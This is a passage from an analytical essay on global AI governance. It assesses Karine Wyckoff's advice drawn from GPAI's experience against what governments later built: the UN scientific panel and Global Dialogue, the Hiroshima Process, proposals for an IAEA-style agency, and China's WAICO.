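Some of this has already appeared. The OECD has released a first version of the toolkit under GPAI, with a search function that helps officials find policy examples from other countries, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*. A second version of the reporting framework is receiving submissions, and the OECD has begun to analyse them in *Inside AI risk management*. For the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations*, published in September 2026, researchers interviewed organisations in several regions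 about how they use and govern agentic systems.

Much of the ministers' list continues work the OECD was doing before the merger, such as the catalogue of tools. The members had asked for the merged body to keep GPAI's identity, and it has kept the name, but GPAI's old small applied projects, such as the privacy demonstration with Singapore, have no obvious successors on the list. That kind of work now belongs mostly to the centres.

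Wyckoff's direct channel to soft law exists, because GPAI's work now reaches the right officials. According to the OECD's page *About AIGO*, the Digital Policy Committee oversees the organisation's AI policy work through a working party of national officials. The first agentic AI report's reference code places it under that committee. But none of the projects the ministers listed in New Delhi was a new OECD recommendation or a revision of the existing one. The OECD can adopt a standard quickly when governments want it to. Its experts began work on the AI Principles in 2018, and its members adopted them in May 2019. More than two years after the merger, GPAI has produced definitions, data and guidance that could contribute to a standard.

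## Wyckoff's advice for new AI bodies and how it has fared

Wyckoff published his commentary on 20 September 2024. Two days later the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about governing it. His advice came too late to stop the UN from creating new bodies. But governments took another eleven months to settle the design of the two bodies, so the bodies' record is still a fair test of whether his concerns were the right ones.

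### The advice

In his Brookings commentary, Wyckoff drew these lessons from GPAI for the UN:

- Bring together the organisations, agencies, companies and standards bodies already working on AI, many of them outside the UN, instead of running the work through UN agencies.
- Use or adapt an existing organisation with a good record before building a new one.
- Do not let inclusiveness outweigh speed and capacity, since a body can add members later, as GPAI did.
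- Secure the money first, at least US$5–7 million a year for five years, and expect strings if it comes from technology companies or rich countries.
- Write a precise mandate with milestones and practical targets.

Few people would argue with the last two. The first three are more contentious, because the bodies with good records and quick procedures mostly belong to rich countries. If the UN followed this advice, much of the leadership would stay with the G7 and Wyckoff's former employer, the OECD.

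One troubled partnership is also weak evidence for such general rules. GPAI had problems with its structure, money and mission all at once, so nobody can tell whether fixing one of them would have been enough. It is especially weak evidence for reusing an existing organisation, because GPAI borrowed the OECD's staff from the start and struggled anyway. It also never tried to regulate or inspect anyone. Wyckoff needs a broader theory of how governments co-operate before he can apply GPAI's lessons to the UN.

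### The regime complex

After the Second World War, governments founded treaty-based organisations to deal with shared problems. Wyckoff writes that "regime complexes" have since supplanted this approach. A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping international bodies that work on one subject, with none in charge of the others. Climate policy is a common example. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists UN treaties, the IPCC, the Green Climate Fund, development banks and a coalition of cities among its parts.

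Wyckoff's example for AI is the route from the G7's early meetings to the OECD AI Principles and then to the G20. A small group of similar countries takes up an idea quickly, an organisation with expert staff turns it into a text, and a larger group then adopts the text. China, as a G20 member, ended up supporting principles that were written without it.

But countries can agree on a text and still disagree about what it means in practice. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, point out that every G20 member supports fairness in AI. In the EU that has meant moving to ban facial recognition, while China permits technology that recognises people's ethnicity.

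In February 2025 Wyckoff and three co-authors extended the theory in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025). They argue for a "network of networks" modelled on the internet, which has no central governing body and can send traffic around a failed connection. They accept that some efforts will duplicate others, but consider this useful because governments can see which efforts work and the failure of one does not stop the rest. They also describe the G7's 2016 meeting more modestly than Wyckoff had, as a Japanese proposal to study "networked AI".

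The internet comparison is flawed because a country with no vote at the OECD can't get one by going through UNESCO, whereas internet traffic can take another path and still deliver the same message. The authors do want more governments involved, and they give the UN a "vital organizing function" in spreading access to AI. They disclose that Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, and that Facebook, Google and Microsoft are donor members of CEPS, the Brussels think tank that co-produced the paper. Both institutions say that donors do not influence their findings, but the funding is relevant because large AI companies would probably prefer a spread of voluntary forums to a single regulator.

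Roberts and colleagues, who have no stake in GPAI, also prefer improving existing bodies to building a central one, and suggest the OECD as a temporary source of expert guidance. But they call the present regime complex "weak" because its members mostly work separately, and think it needs much better co-ordination. Companies can also take advantage of the overlap between international bodies that write AI standards by picking the one they like best.

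### Who follows through

Wyckoff also claims that, because the presidencies of groups like the G7 rotate, the network itself acts as a "secretariat" that provides continuity and follow-through.

The AI summits, which he counts as part of the network, are evidence against this. Governments have met at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi since 2023. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, write that the series has no central secretariat, no transparent way of choosing hosts, and no system for tracking governments' promises from the previous summit. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, but it set up no way to check on its voluntary commitments.

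The Hiroshima Process seems to support Wyckoff's advice better. Japan started it during its G7 presidency in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, to agree on guidance for companies developing the most advanced AI. By the end of the year the G7 had adopted principles and a voluntary code of conduct. According to Kerry and colleagues, 49 governments outside the G7 then joined a group supporting the code, and the OECD developed a system for companies to report on how they apply it.

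The OECD's reporting system was updated in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of G7 digital ministers. In June the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, and held a working lunch with executives from several AI companies. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, according to the August 2026 Brookings briefing, which Wyckoff co-wrote.

The leaders did not cancel anything, and companies are still sending in reports. The process survived the leaders' loss of interest because the OECD has permanent staff working on it, while the summits have no such staff and very little follow-up. The continuity that Wyckoff credits to the network seems to come mostly from one organisation within it. This is a good reason to use an organisation with a proven record, but it only weakly supports calling the network a secretariat.

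### The case for a central agency

In spring 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They modeled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear standards, monitors compliance and controls access to materials. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea.

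A network of voluntary forums can't do any of those things to a government or company that refuses to take part. If the worst dangers come from a few very powerful systems, one reckless developer might cause a disaster even if all the others had signed codes of conduct. Wyckoff does not address this argument in his commentary, but Kerry and colleagues do, calling attempts to centralise AI governance "premature and ill-suited" to such a complex and changing technology.

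Roberts and colleagues think an IAEA for AI would fail because governments do not agree on what counts as harm from AI, and developers do not depend on a scarce material like nuclear fuel. They also argue that the agency would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work. Even the IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantive powers only after governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

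The point about scarce materials is less convincing for the largest AI systems. The UN's new panel reported in July 2026 that the United States and China hold roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Inspectors would therefore have relatively few places to visit, but they could do little without both governments' consent. The United States seems unlikely to consent to inspections soon, since in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members, even though the panel only writes reports.

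The other argument for the UN concerns who gets a say. Roberts and colleagues warn that some states may ignore the OECD's work because they see it as mostly European, whereas a UN body would have authority from nearly every government. Wyckoff answers that a small body can become inclusive over time, but GPAI's later members had to accept principles that others had already written.

Wyckoff has a point, though, that including everyone does not get the work done. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by early 2024, fewer than a quarter of them had worked with UNESCO to put its proposed policy tools into practice.

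### What governments built

The UN now has its panel and Global Dialogue. China has promoted a separate World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries agreed to establish in July 2026.

| | UN scientific panel | UN Global Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, with staff from several UN bodies | Yearly meeting of governments and outside groups | New organisation, tentatively based in Shanghai |
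| Budget | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | Unclear |
| Mandate | Yearly scientific assessment, with no policy recommendations | Up to two days of discussion, with a summary by the co-chairs | Co-operation on AI innovation |
| Added value | A shared assessment for all governments, overlapping with other expert reports | A forum that includes China and countries outside the smaller clubs | Possible Chinese help for countries developing AI, with few firm commitments |

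The UN did not build a new organisation to support the new panel. According to the UN's *FAQ*, its digital office co-ordinates a secretariat that includes people from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. The experts come from universities, companies and civil society, and no UN body reviews or approves their findings. This is closer to convening an outside community than Wyckoff might have feared.

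But he had also warned against dividing the work among UN agencies, and some of that has happened. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke describes UN bodies competing for mandates and for a shrinking pool of donor money. Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, reports that governments did not want the digital office to run the secretariat. They preferred to draw on AI expertise from across the UN, but the digital office ended up co-ordinating it.

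The UN took nearly 17 months after the Compact to appoint the panel's members, in February 2026, whereas the G7 had started the Hiroshima Process and agreed its code of conduct within a single year. Governments caused the delay, as Wyckoff would have expected in a large forum. The experts then worked fast: the panel first met on 3 March, and the UN (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, ahead of a full report due in 2027. By comparison, Oweke notes that each IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years.

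### A clear mandate without secure money

The UN gave its panel a better mandate than GPAI gave its experts, with a clearer boundary between evidence and policy. In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly asks for a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and covers existing research on non-military AI. The panel's co-chairs, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

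The UN panel's subject is very broad, and its preliminary report covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, human rights and child safety. The report also overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, produced by an expert panel that the UK convened and Bengio chaired. The UN overstates the difference when it describes its panel as filling a gap that no existing body addresses. The UN panel's contribution is an assessment that belongs to all UN members, including those with little AI expertise of their own.

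The UN panel's modest mandate did not win over the United States. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025, but the United States demanded a recorded vote on its members the following February. They were approved 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Negotiators had brought Washington into GPAI in 2020 by narrowing GPAI's role, but the panel's role was already narrow, and Washington objected to the UN taking on the subject at all.

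The funding arrangements follow almost none of Wyckoff's advice. The resolution provides for staff support "within existing resources" and encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. In February 2026, a journalist asked how this could work when the UN was warning that it might run out of money by July. Guterres answered, in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, that there would be "a lot of possibilities" for finding funds and that governments had to pay their dues, but he gave no budget.

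Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which is rooted in technology wealth, have since contributed. The preliminary report did not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its* a week after the report came out. Without those figures, outsiders cannot compare the panel's income with Wyckoff's minimum. The panel's reliance on voluntary money is a weakness that GPAI's secretariat also had.

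Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has a five-year guarantee. The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the General Assembly may reconsider the terms of both at a review of the Compact due in 2027.

### Doubts about the panel's independence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel has not shown how it protects that independence. Members must declare their interests, but the panel had not published the declarations. Nor had it explained how it chose its topics or settled disagreements, although part of its job is to document where scientists disagree. The critics also want a clearer separation between the experts and the digital office, which has its own policy work. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat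 on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism hardly comes from people opposed to the idea.

Some of these gaps come from the resolution. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed operating rules, so they left 40 people who meet mostly online to write their own. Four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture.

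The criticism grew sharper in September. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". These ties do not prove that anyone changed a finding, but they make the missing details about money and interests harder to excuse. They are also the kind of problem Wyckoff had in mind when he warned about strings attached to funding.

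### The Global Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The Brookings briefing describes all 193 UN members as taking part, but the co-chairs' summary lists delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. By either count, the meeting included many governments outside the G7 and GPAI. The co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, a choice that the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* presents as a move away from the "usual clique of Western nations".

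The wider membership brought different priorities. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. A smaller body might have missed that difference or chosen the priority its own members preferred.

As a convener, the Dialogue follows Wyckoff's first piece of advice fairly closely. It has no power to regulate, and it invites companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. Its practical targets are much weaker. The main one is for the co-chairs of the second session, in New York in May 2027, to seek "common understandings" on AI governance priorities.

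The Brookings briefing includes a summary of a closed discussion held later in July. Several participants saw the Dialogue as a qualified success, while others found it abstract. One thought the UN's most plausible role was as the conductor of an orchestra, co-ordinating existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks. That sounds a lot like Wyckoff, but the summary does not name the speakers, so there is no basis for attributing the remark to him.

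The UN system has also continued to create new bodies. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, the AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting in Geneva. The ITU helped launch the commission, which had about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft.

### China's alternative

WAICO goes further against Wyckoff's advice, since it would be an entirely new organisation. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and at a conference in Shanghai a year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. GPAI also had 29 members just before its merger, but the two groups are very different. Participants in the July 2026 discussion said that WAICO's signatories included no Western countries and few African ones. They also saw more "optics" than clear commitments in it, though only days had passed since the signing.

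Chinese officials present the organisation as a way for countries to deepen co-operation on innovation. Submissions to the Dialogue showed that many governments want that kind of help, and China could contribute by paying for computing power or training. Participants said China has so far helped other countries more by releasing open AI models than through diplomatic commitments.

WAICO also points to a weakness of regime complexes that Wyckoff doesn't discuss. When no body is in charge, countries dissatisfied with the existing bodies can set up rival ones, and the Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024 that this was especially likely between the United States and China. Wyckoff praises the network for accommodating diversity and encouraging new ideas, but that openness also leaves room for a Chinese-led organisation that may compete with the OECD and the UN.
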